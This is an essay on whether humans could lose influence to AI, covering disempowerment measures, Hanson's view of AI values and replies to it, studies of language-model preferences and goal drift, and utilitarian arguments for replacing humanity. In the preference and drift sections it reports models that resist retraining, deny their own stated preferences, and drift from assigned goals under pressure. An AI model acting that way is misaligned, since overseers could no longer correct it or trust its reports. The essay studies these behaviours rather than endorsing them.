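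Some human work may keep its value because people want a human to do it. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the late 1990s, but people still watch humans play. Many would presumably pay extra for a human priest or nanny. The money would come mostly from other humans, though, so this part of the economy would shrink relative to the rest as humans' share of spending fell. In the earlier example, human spending fell to a tenth of the economy. If people spent half of that on each other's work, human jobs would amount to 5% of the economy. That might be enough to live on, but going on strike would give people little leverage.

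Jobs that the law reserves for humans, such as judge or trustee, carry more influence, but only as long as the people in them can understand what they are signing and are free to refuse.

### What people already hand over

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, examined how far people let an AI assistant do their thinking. It covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. One Claude model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, adopt the AI's moral judgements in place of their own, or leave it to make decisions that ought to reflect their values. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word. A few came back to say that they regretted it and that "it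 wasn't me".

About one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of false beliefs. Severe cases of the other two risks were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. At a hundred million conversations a day, there would be about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

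The ratings mostly measure what could go wrong. Signs that something had gone wrong were less common, with 0.048% of conversations showing a user taking on a distorted belief and 0.018% showing a user acting against their own values. The researchers found no user who had adopted a moral judgement that wasn't really their own. But they could only have found one who said so in the same conversation, and people seldom notice when they have absorbed someone else's judgement.

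The risks also seem to be growing. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of this. More vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant. Users also rated the risky conversations higher than average, which fits the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people will hand over influence because they like the results. Training models on raw approval could make the problem worse. The researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that its scores did little to encourage or discourage such behaviour.

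These figures are self-reported, since two of the four authors work at Anthropic and its models did the rating. The other two authors helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The models' ratings were within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-step scale. The researchers published their prompts so others can run the same test on other assistants.

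The study provides very little evidence about whether society as a whole is losing influence to AI. A man who lets a chatbot write his love letters has lost some control of his own life, but this doesn't reduce human influence over the economy. A bank could hand all its lending to a program without any conversation that the raters would have flagged. One model that slightly shifted the opinions of millions of people in the same direction might also change a country's politics without a single severe case.

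Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures of AI's influence. They would track AI's share of national income separately from labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. They would also measure how much of what people read and watch is mostly AI-made, and treat the complexity of new laws as a rough sign of whether humans can still follow them.

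Labour's share of American income has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a steep fall would be a clear sign that AI was replacing human workers. But people could lose influence before that happened, because a loan officer who only signs off on an AI's decisions still draws a salary. The share of decisions made by AI could also rise without owners losing influence, since the AI might be faithfully carrying out what they want. To check whether they still had influence, the trustees of a packaging firm run by AI would have to ask for something the AI had advised against, such as a cleaner river, and then send somebody to test the water.

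## Whether AI values would be further from ours than our descendants' values

Suppose most influence passes to AI. Judged by present values, this makes the world worse only if AI's values are further from ours than the values of the people who would otherwise have been in charge. Hanson doubts that AI's values would be further from ours.

### Why Hanson thinks AI is not a special case

Hanson sees no obvious limit to what humans could come to value, since people have brought up children to believe in arranged marriage or in romantic love, and to worship their ancestors or nobody. Genetic engineering would widen the range of values humans could hold, and brain editing would do the same for emulated minds. Other AI could in principle hold any values, but he expects the first such systems to work near humans, in roles that humans used to fill, and so to have fairly human values.

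In conversations that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson compares instilling values in AI with bringing up children. Parents and schools press a child to act as if she shared their values, and eventually she mostly does. Companies have a similar reason to make products that act as if they shared their customers' values, since few banks would buy a loan program that clients found cold or baffling. Hanson sees no reason why this pressure should work on children but not on AI.

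*AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, written after a series of recorded conversations about AI risk, predicts that AI values will drift along with human values while AI is a small part of the economy. Once AI dominates the economy, it predicts, AI values will keep drifting, but humans will have less influence on their direction. It suggests that even then, our AIs would differ from AIs descended from another species as much as we differ from that species.

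Katja Grace, an AI researcher, objected in a conversation with Hanson that it is mostly people's means that have changed, while underlying ends such as happiness have hardly changed. Hanson replied that people in the ancient world cared much less about happiness than we do. Grace also suspected that human values stay within limits because humans are a particular kind of animal. Hanson answered that the main lesson of anthropology is how varied human values can be.

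They may disagree partly because the distance between values depends on how specifically we describe them. Hanson describes someone who loves a particular song but might not mind people forgetting it as long as they still liked hip hop, or losing hip hop as long as they liked music, or even losing music as long as they enjoyed something difficult and expressive that rewarded skill. Hanson knows of no principle for deciding where to stop. Our grandchildren's values will be far from ours if we compare favorite songs, but even an AI that enjoyed composing proofs might be close if we compare the love of difficult and expressive things. We should use the same level for AI and for our descendants, whichever level we choose.

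The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI will very likely destroy everything of value, says he would be mostly fine with a civilisation that filled the galaxy with the values of China in 2000 BC, or of most other past human societies. He credits this to features of biological humans. He also thinks that most ancient people would come to approve of our world, including its rejection of slavery. Hanson countered that they would mind that we no longer worship their gods, honour their family lines or defer to our elders, and that we are more self-indulgent and promiscuous.

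Mowshowitz's comparison fits the definition of value distance, because it is about how well a whole world would serve someone. But he is only one judge, and he knows those societies only from a distance. Someone who imagined living in one of them as a slave might judge it less favorably.

### Who should mind faster change

Hanson concedes that AI may bring faster change, and that faster change makes value drift worse for people with intermediate discount rates. A discount rate is how much less someone cares about each year than about the year before. At a rate of 1%, next year matters 99% as much as this year.

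Suppose that drift eventually makes the world worthless by present values, and that this happens all at once, after 1,000 years without AI or after 50 years with it. If every year before then is equally good, the share of the future's value that drift destroys is

(1 − *r*)^*T*

where *r* is the yearly discount rate and *T* is the number of years before the world becomes worthless.

| Discount rate | Share lost if drift takes 1,000 years | Share lost if drift takes 50 years |
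|---|---|---|
| 20% | Almost nothing | 0.001% |
| 1% | 0.004% | 60.5% |
| 0.001% | 99% | 99.95% |

Whether faster value drift from AI matters to someone depends on how much she discounts the future. At 20% a year, she hardly cares what happens in 50 years, so AI makes almost no difference to her. At 0.001%, she loses nearly everything she values whether values drift quickly or slowly. Only someone with a rate in between, such as 1%, has much reason to object to AI speeding up the drift.

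Hanson adds that altruists should tie their discount rates to the pace of change instead of the calendar. If everything happened 20 times faster, someone who had discounted at 1% a year would discount at about 18%, and her loss after 50 years would fall back to 0.004%. This makes sense for someone who cares about the future in general, but less sense for a mother who wants her daughter to have a good old age, because she needs the next eighty years to go well however much happens in them.

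The example also assumes that AI changes only the speed of drift, not its extent. If human nature keeps pulling values back towards a centre, human drift might never make the world worthless. A very patient person would then lose nothing without AI and nearly everything with it, so she would have more reason to object to AI than anyone else. The point about discount rates therefore holds only if Hanson is right about plasticity.

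### What biology prevents and what training makes likely

Garfinkel replied that AI need not share the strong biases that biology gives humans. Nearly all humans feel pain, need other people for their first ten years, and grow attached to whoever looks after them. People who wanted a culture in which parents didn't care about their children would have to work at it in every generation, but an engineer can build a program that doesn't care about children by never giving it that concern.

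Readers of Hanson's 2018 post made related objections. One argued that the values that win a competition depend on the kind of creature competing. Even chimpanzees seem to have somewhat different values from ours, and AI reproduces unlike any animal, so it might treat us as we treat wolves or rats. Another pointed out that Hanson's own book about ems uses social science to predict how they will live and love, which would make little sense if human moral psychology were as changeable as he suggests.

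The comparison with children has a similar weakness. In an online discussion of Hanson's conversations, one participant argued that upbringing works because the brain's structure and rules of growth constrain what a child learns. A machine without those constraints could have the same upbringing and turn out very different.

Garfinkel's reply is most convincing for the next century or two. Without AI, most people would still be born with brains like ours, so even a moderately strange AI would be further from us than our great-grandchildren. Over thousands of years, genetic engineering and brain editing could weaken the biological biases. Some people expect superhuman AI to bring such technology within decades. But AI would then have partly caused any change in human values that followed, so that change can't show what would have happened without AI.

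Another reader noted that AI values can change with the next software update. If companies released a new version every year, AI would go through 100 versions in a century, while 100 human generations take 2,500 years. Updates are easier to reverse than cultural change, though. A bank that disliked its new loan program could reinstall the old one, but a government has no similar way to restore the values of 1950. The ease of changing AI values is therefore dangerous mainly when nobody notices a change, or when the people who control the updates want something that others don't.

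AI could in principle hold a vast range of values, nearly all of them unlike ours, but training doesn't select among them at random. Developers train language models on human writing and then on people's judgements of their answers, which should favour behaviour that people like. But different values can produce the same behaviour. A loan program might treat clients well because it aims at their welfare, at their repeat business or at high ratings, and the bank might not find out which until the clients had nowhere else to go.

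### The charge of "othering"

Hanson suggests in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that the best single explanation for people's different opinions about AI risk is how much they treat AIs as an alien group. People who are partial to their own race or nation tend to think worse of outsiders' abilities and motives, and to see outsiders as all alike. He sees the same pattern in people who want AI to be "thoroughly brainwashed to love us", which is more than we ask of most humans.

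Hanson's evidence is that people who expect AIs to start with stranger values also tend to expect them to change faster, lie more and coordinate better in a revolt. These people also tend to place less value on AIs' experiences. Hanson finds this puzzling unless some common attitude produces all these opinions. But someone could hold most of them just because they believe AI minds will work very differently from human minds. Hanson grants that seeing differences can make people partial, as well as the reverse.

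A reader of the post thought the two sides were talking about different things. Hanson imagines AIs with beliefs and values of their own, while many of his opponents imagine a thoughtless optimising process, like automated factories that keep building self-driving cars after humans are gone. If values are whatever an agent's choices aim at, those factories might still have values, but few people would feel kinship with them.

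In an earlier post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson criticised the philosopher David Chalmers for writing that an AI merely neutral about some of our values would not preserve them in the long run. Hanson found only three reasons to fear robots, all of which apply equally to foreigners: an inherited fear of strangers, being outbid by richer people, and war or theft. He thinks differing values matter mainly to the fear of strangers, which he considers a poor guide in the modern world. He adds that differing values can even reduce competition, since rich robots who preferred mountain views would leave the houses with sea views to us.

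That works for views, but robots who cared nothing for the sea might still want the land beside it for power stations.

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith assesses the charge that worrying about AI risk unfairly treats AIs as outsiders. He points out that tolerance has always had limits. If Bob likes murdering people and you don't, you have good reason to worry when Bob gains power. Carlsmith also rejects the idea that the best-known people who worry about AI risk are prejudiced against minds made of silicon, since Yudkowsky and those who agree with him are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs that can feel.

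In Carlsmith's reconstruction of Hanson's argument, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill people, seize property and overthrow governments, and more likely to create a future with almost no value. Hanson thinks both beliefs are false, so he concludes that the extra fear is arbitrary partiality. This conclusion depends on the beliefs being false, and to show that they are, Hanson claims that AIs will be more like us than the worriers expect and that future humans will be less like us.

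Carlsmith thinks Hanson argues too little for the claim about AIs. In his view, Hanson moves too quickly from the fact that companies will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the conclusion that AI values will resemble ours in the ways that matter. Hanson also assumes that the law will still protect humans when AIs hold most of the hard power, and he seldom says how alien would be too alien. He dismisses an AI that turns everything into paperclips as a cartoonish extreme and expects a varied society instead. Carlsmith wonders whether variety would make the future much better if it only meant many kinds of office supplies instead of one.

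Carlsmith finds the claim about future humans more interesting, though he suspects that Hanson overestimates how much our values would horrify ancient Greeks who had thought them over. If human values really would drift until our descendants made a world that was worthless to us, Carlsmith argues, anyone who cared about the future would have a reason to influence those descendants more, rather than a reason to relax about AI.

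Hanson could answer that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad test, because almost anyone is glad of the process that produced their values. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad we hadn't interfered with their values. A better test is whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad they hadn't made us more like them. Perhaps they would. If we could persuade Aristotle that slavery is wrong, he would agree that preventing its abolition would have been a mistake. But Hanson can't easily make this argument, because he thinks reason has had little to do with how values change.

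Carlsmith is still somewhat uncomfortable with controlling the values of future people, and thinks Hanson is right to connect this with controlling the values of AIs. But Carlsmith's objections leave the charge of othering with little force of its own. If AI values would be much further from ours than our descendants' values, fear of AI is not arbitrary, and calling it prejudice doesn't help us find out whether they would be.

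### What language models prefer

Language models allow researchers to examine the values of other AI directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each model had to say which it preferred, and the researchers repeated the questions with the options in the opposite order. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which reflects how much the answers waver. The chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

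*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, for example, a model should choose the better one about 84% of the time. If no such numbers fit a model's answers, its preferences are incoherent.

Utilities fitted the preferences of larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, in under 1% of the sampled sets of three options. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

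Some of the preferences seemed familiar. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force. They also discounted future money much as people tend to, with the discount growing steeply at first and more slowly later. Other preferences were strange. To find how a model trades one country's lives against another's, the researchers fitted a curve for *N* lives in each country:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

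If *a* is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and *b* is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States, one Japanese life is worth about ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. GPT-4o's answers implied roughly that ratio, and also that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues warn that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

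A person with those preferences would be unusual, but the answers had no consequences, and the models could only choose A or B. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) avoids such artificial questions by studying real conversations, and arranges the values found there into a hierarchy. But an assistant trained to be helpful will display helpfulness whatever other aims it might have.

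Models also don't reliably do what their stated preferences suggest. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found large differences between stated and revealed preferences. It also reviews one that found a model's apparent consistency depends strongly on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the method of asking affects the gap between stated and revealed preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models had to choose actions with uncertain outcomes. The preferences researchers inferred from these choices described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

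*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made models perform the tasks they chose, so their choices had real consequences. All 20 models, from ten providers, had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier found that larger models' utilities were more similar to each other than smaller models' were, and suspected that overlapping training data was the cause.

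This agreement gives Hanson some support. If AI values were as likely to land in one place as another, models from ten providers would rarely agree, so training seems to pull AI values towards a centre, as biology may do for humans. But the agreement doesn't show how close that centre is to human values. It also means the models could share faults. When many people make mistakes independently, their mistakes partly cancel out, but if every model undervalued the lives of people in the same country, replacing one model with another wouldn't fix that.

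None of these experiments can show what a powerful system would pursue. A loan officer on probation is polite to every client, but her manager learns little from this about how she would run the bank if nobody could dismiss her. Language models are in a similar position, because developers can correct or replace them and train them to give answers that people like. A much more powerful system would also have options that no experiment includes. Its preference for one kind of office work would matter little, but if it set the world's health budgets, an odd way of weighing some lives against others could matter enormously. Alarming results are uncertain evidence too, since a model that gives a disturbing answer in a survey might never act on it.

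### Whether models stay the same

An AI that started near human values might not stay there. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how well models keep to a goal by putting four of them in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each had a written goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Each then received news articles and emails that put pressure on it to pursue a conflicting goal, such as profit, but no instruction to change goals. The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget invested in line with the original goal, compared with a run without pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2.

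When the instructions only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to pursue profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to reduce emissions. The researchers couldn't tell whether the difference was because the models preferred lower emissions or because the messages differed in persuasiveness. Telling models to completely ignore the other goal greatly reduced the drift. The most effective messages appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers deliberately train into models.

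Some models also had to pursue profit for a while as a means to lower emissions, and then switch back. This tested for an early sign of intrinsification, as in the doctor who comes to want her colleagues' approval for its own sake. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its original goal after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

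The models may have drifted because they copied their own past behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced the models' earlier actions with nonsense, longer stretches of nonsense led to more drift. Inserting an equally long message that repeated a single token had much less effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result. They consider this evidence only suggestive because most correlations between the nonsense test and the original drift were not statistically significant.

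Newer models resisted pressure better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same kind of simulated fund and found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then let the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and generally increased the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version where the goal had also changed partway through.

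These models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones. Inherited drift could still matter if AI agents increasingly continue one another's work. It resembles drift along a line of descent, as in the charity whose successive directors gradually stopped feeding children. One difference is that a stronger AI can adopt a weaker one's mistake just by reading the record.

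However, an AI can keep to an assigned goal without having good values. In another of Menon and colleagues' simulations, an AI ran the queue in an emergency room with instructions to put insured patients first, while messages and patients' deaths put pressure on it to treat the sickest first. A nurse who disobeyed those instructions and treated the sickest first would be keeping to her values. Arike and colleagues likewise tested only goals they wrote into the instructions. They recommend studying the goals that models acquire in training. Those goals would matter most if humans no longer gave the instructions.

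Developers can also change what a model prefers by retraining it. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model so that its preferences matched those of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on American census data. The model's political bias fell, and the change carried over to new situations. A company could use the same method to move a model's values closer to the public's or further away.

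Larger models may be less willing to accept such changes. The same researchers asked models to compare futures in which some of their own preferences had reversed. The larger the model, the more it tended to disfavour reversals of its strongest preferences. The researchers don't take this as evidence that present models actively resist retraining, but Arike and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to. An AI that succeeded would be less likely to drift, but people would have no way to correct the values it started with.

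## Why people who care about values object to being replaced

Even if AI's values would be further from ours than our descendants' values, we would still need to explain why that is a loss. People who object to replacement say that the world's resources would go to ends we don't care about, that the successors might feel nothing, that people and traditions we love would disappear, and that humans alive at the time could lose their lives or homes. If an objection applies equally to ordinary value drift, it gives us no special reason to fear AI.

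### Resources spent on the wrong ends

Yudkowsky claims in *Value is Fragile* that a future which doesn't inherit human morals in reliable detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with aims he could never understand, but he thinks such a galaxy would arise only if its makers had inherited our morals and the standards by which we revise them. Otherwise he expects something dull, like a universe full of paperclips.

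In his examples, a mind has nearly all human values but lacks one. Without our dislike of repetition, it might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. If it wanted the feelings people enjoy but didn't care whether they were true, it could spend eternity feeling that it had just helped a friend without ever helping anyone.

Humans want novelty for its own sake because evolution happened to make us that way, and Yudkowsky expects most other minds to lack that desire. He argues that the usefulness of trying new things wouldn't make every intelligent mind get bored, because it only justifies so much trying. A restaurant might test new dishes until it finds one that sells, and then serve it for thirty years.

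In his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith describes extremal Goodhart, the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument that value is fragile. Suppose a city judges its parks by counting trees. This works well for its existing parks, because people enjoy the leafier ones more. But of all possible parks, the one with the most trees is a plantation too dense to walk through. Two measures that match on familiar options can diverge completely on extreme ones, and a powerful AI could reach those extremes. If its values were slightly wrong, the outcome it ranked best might be no better by our values than one picked at random.

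Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because it needs a much fuller account of when the two measures diverge. He also cites Katja Grace's remark that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific kinds of small difference. *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fairly robust once fully specified, and that the fragile step is defining them. An AI that wanted everything we want, plus something else it gave little weight, could still make a good world. A commenter there added that things can be plentiful without anyone aiming at them, as carbon dioxide is today.

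### Whether drift loses the same thing

In *value deathism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov argues that value drift is the same kind of loss as a sudden takeover. He was answering the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had written that human values have always changed and will probably keep changing alongside AI. He was also answering Hanson, who had called it "ok (if not ideal)" for our descendants' values to differ from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors'.

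Nesov compares this attitude to the way people persuade themselves that death is good, or isn't really the end, because they can't avoid it. But a loss we can't prevent is still a loss. If future agents have different values from ours, the future will serve our values less well than it could have, even if the change was gradual.

This is arithmetically correct. In the earlier weighted-average example, closeness to present values fell by 0.29 whether the cause was replacement or drift. Hanson concedes some loss when he writes "if not ideal", so he and Nesov disagree mainly about how much that loss matters.

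Several readers of Nesov's post replied that they want some of their values to change. One wanted future decisions to be made by people who had seen what the future was like. Another pointed out that his ancestors condemned lending at interest, but he thought they would have changed their minds if they had seen how well loans work now. Such changes count as reflection rather than drift, so there is less change to regret, but we should still regret the drift that remains.

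A third reader thought the two sides meant different things by "our values". Hanson and Goertzel seemed to mean the outlook of modern, educated Westerners, which is recent and keeps changing. Yudkowsky seemed to mean what nearly every civilisation has shared, such as the belief that you shouldn't stab someone who has just saved your life. If so, past drift may have eroded little of what Yudkowsky wants to protect, but AI could still erode a great deal of it.

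Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, uses the similarity between drift and replacement to argue against people who fear AI. He was responding to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Hanson's summary, they argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception, and that training likewise tells us little about what an AI will want once it is powerful. They also argue that most things it could want would lead it to kill us, and that it would probably feel no joy afterwards. Hanson objects that this reasoning would condemn any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. He doubts that joy is rare, that training tells us nothing about later wants, and that people could influence AI only at the beginning.

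A commenter, Falk Lieder, thought a taste for ice cream was predictable after all, because animals evolve simple detectors for useful things such as food, and those detectors can also respond to inventions they didn't evolve to find. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism this way. Perhaps we can predict that training will go wrong, but not how.

Hanson's objection succeeds against the argument as he summarises it. Defenders of the argument can repair it with Garfinkel's point that biology biases humans towards certain values, but Hanson denies that this bias limits our descendants much.

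### How small a difference would be enough

If small differences in values could ruin the future, other humans would be a danger too. Carlsmith has friends who would accept living in a machine that gave them perfect experiences, or repeating the best experience forever. Yudkowsky gives both as examples of a future without value. Unless the friends would change their minds on reflection, they are as bad as paperclip-makers by his standards.

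People who seem alike can also want very different things when their values are taken to extremes. Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness and minimize suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about preventing suffering. Both would fund the same hospital today, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might empty it. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander's comparison with the San Francisco area's trains, where any line will take you from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but the lines then split and end in different cities.

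Yudkowsky's explanation of why AI values would go astray also seems to fit humans. If you have a false belief about a bridge, you may find out when it collapses. Nothing comparable happens with values, so a mind that resolves its inconsistencies could end up with any of many different sets of values. Carlsmith asks which part of this doesn't apply to people. Humans start out more like each other than like AIs, but nobody has shown that they are alike enough to end up with similar values.

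Taken to its limit, the argument would lead you to distrust even your future self, because reading a book or falling in love might change your values. It would imply that only your present self could safely rule the universe. Carlsmith calls this distrust of everyone else a deeper "atheism". He doesn't hold the view, and neither does Yudkowsky. He thinks many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips.

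The more fragile value is claimed to be, the less the argument from fragility counts against AI in particular. If even a small difference from our values destroys nearly all value, our grandchildren's values are about as bad as an AI's. AI is a special danger only if value survives differences as large as those among humans but not larger ones.

Carlsmith suggests that part of the trouble comes from imagining one agent with total power. We have never had to find out what our neighbours would do as dictators of the universe, because laws and rival powers stop anyone from becoming one. Dividing power among many AIs wouldn't be enough, though, if none of them wanted anything good. He concludes that good values need enough power behind them to protect them, but not total power.

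A commenter on the essay took this further, arguing that every birth adds someone with different values and slightly reduces everyone else's share of power, yet few of us would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The commenter doubted that adding AIs would have to be worse, as long as they weren't warlike and didn't form a natural coalition against humans. That seems right about AIs who trade with us and obey the same laws, but much depends on whether some AIs would be warlike or form such a coalition.

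### Successors who might feel nothing

Yudkowsky also imagines a mind with every human value except concern for experience. It would make real discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. He says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. Bostrom's society without consciousness raises the same fear about a whole economy.

Ordinary drift carries no such risk. Our great-grandchildren will have human brains and will feel pleasure and pain, however odd their values become. Carlsmith knows people who would give this difference less weight than Yudkowsky does, because they see a looser connection between consciousness and moral importance.

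The usual argument that emulations would be conscious relies on gradual replacement. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents it as a challenge to its own view. Suppose surgeons replace one of the loan officer's neurons with a chip that does exactly the same job. It would be strange if that made any difference to her experience. They then replace the rest one by one, until her whole brain is silicon. If no step made a difference, she is still conscious.

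A sceptic can answer that small changes add up, as they did when technicians edited her em 1% at a time. Asking her wouldn't help, because the chips make her speak exactly as she did before, so she would say she felt fine even if her experience had been fading.

The specialists surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave a median estimate of a 90% chance that computers could in principle be conscious, and the most common answer was 100%. Some cited gradual replacement as a reason for thinking it possible.

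But that argument starts with a conscious brain, so it doesn't apply to AI that isn't copied from one. Someone might think there is a 90% chance that machines can be conscious and, if they can, a 50% chance that a particular AI is. That gives a 45% chance that this AI is conscious. If she handed the world over to it, then by her own estimate it is more likely than not that nobody would be left to care about anything.

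### Attachment to particular people and traditions

Some objections would remain even if the successors were conscious and wanted good things. In "Rescuing Conservatism", the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things, even when we could replace them with somewhat better ones. A museum that burned a good painting to make room for a slightly better one would misunderstand what it means to value paintings. Cohen thought other reasons could outweigh this one, and he didn't apply it to injustice, which has no value to conserve.

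His argument also counts against much value drift, since a language can die or a village choir can stop singing after three centuries without any AI being involved. But replacement may also eliminate particular people, which drift doesn't do. Even a perfect emulation doesn't fully address this concern, because a mother offered an exact copy of her daughter in exchange for the original would refuse.

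The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), argued that the value of what we do now depends on people living after us. He asked readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expected many people in that position to lose interest in their work. A cancer researcher whose cure is forty years away, for example, would have little reason to continue. He expected a similar despair if all humans became infertile, even though that would shorten nobody's life.

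Value drift can leave a priest or a composer in this position, because their work depends on later people caring about the same things. It doesn't do this to the cancer researcher, because people with unfamiliar values still get cancer. The effect of replacement by AI depends on what the AI carried on. The philosopher John Danaher argues that artificial offspring could provide the kind of afterlife that Scheffler had in mind. They might well continue the composer's tradition, but they would have no use for a cure for cancer.

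Bernard Williams defended favouring humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He thought that humans are important to themselves and that this can be a good reason to act. He denied that the universe has a point of view from which humans are important or unimportant. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude, after careful study, that their part of the universe would be better without us. Williams thought that a human who agreed to help them would have misunderstood something, and that the sensible response would be to ask which side that person was on.

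Critics call this mere bias toward one's own species. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, cite Williams as defending the right of communities or species to favour their own members. They ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble racial supremacy, since people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans. They add that favouring members of our own society wouldn't favour all humans. An AI that had been someone's assistant for years might be closer to her than a stranger on another continent.

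Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that some possible AIs would differ from humans in no morally relevant way. We wouldn't owe such AIs appreciably less just because they weren't human, and if we had made them, we would probably owe them more than we owe human strangers.

These objections limit what attachment can justify, but they don't show that it justifies nothing. A father may save his own daughter first without thinking other children matter less, though it would be wrong for him to steal their food for her. Similarly, humans could owe AIs decent treatment without having to hand the world over to them.

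### Wrongs to the living

Humans could object to AIs that killed them or took their homes, whatever the AIs did with the world afterwards, just as you can object to a burglar who shares all your values. Value drift seldom does this kind of harm. Older people may be appalled by the values of the young, but they usually keep their houses and their votes. Drift can lead to such harm, though, if a society comes to approve of persecuting some of its members.

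People can be dispossessed without anyone behaving badly. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income that treats humans and digital minds equally. Suppose a country pays 300 million people $12,000 a year each, and 36 billion digital minds then qualify on the same terms. If the budget stays the same, each payment falls to about $100. That might be enough to run a cheap digital mind for a year, but it wouldn't feed a person for long. The digital minds would also have over 99% of the votes on whether to change the rule.

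The result is the same whether the newcomers are emulations or other AI. A billion copies of one person could outvote everybody else even if the copies had human values.

Killing humans would be wrong even if their replacements were wonderful. But replacement could happen without killing if people freely chose to have fewer children until there were none. The wrongness of killing therefore gives us no reason to reject a peaceful handover that everyone had agreed to.

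### The utilitarian argument for replacement

Some philosophers would favour such a handover. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds with every morally relevant trait we choose, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out our worst traits. Evolution shaped humans to survive rather than to be happy, so we age, want things we can't have and treat each other cruelly. Artificial beings could be wise, kind and permanently healthy.

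Most people agree that we shouldn't impose great harm on future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, for instance by warming the climate. Our choice affects who is born, so the victims would often not have existed otherwise, but that doesn't seem to excuse us. Shiller sees no good reason to treat benefits differently from harms. He argues that if we can make future lives much better with a small sacrifice, we should, even if different beings live them. Since land and energy are limited, he concludes that we should eventually let humanity die out and use those resources for beings with better lives.

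He rules out force and suicide. Each generation of humans would be smaller than the one before, and the last would live alongside its artificial descendants. If human diversity is valuable, he adds, a few small communities could preserve it. He also admits that a sceptic could treat the conclusion as proof that one of his assumptions is false, and he finds it very reasonable to say that we could never know whether we had made conscious minds. But he thinks attachment to our own species biases us against the argument.

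Shulman and Bostrom explain why digital lives might be much better than human ones. An animal that stays in a fire for a few seconds can lose all its future offspring, but no single meal gains it nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, and engineers could remove that imbalance in digital minds. Digital minds could also live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. On a simple utilitarian view, we would have to give such beings everything and let humanity perish once we were no longer useful.

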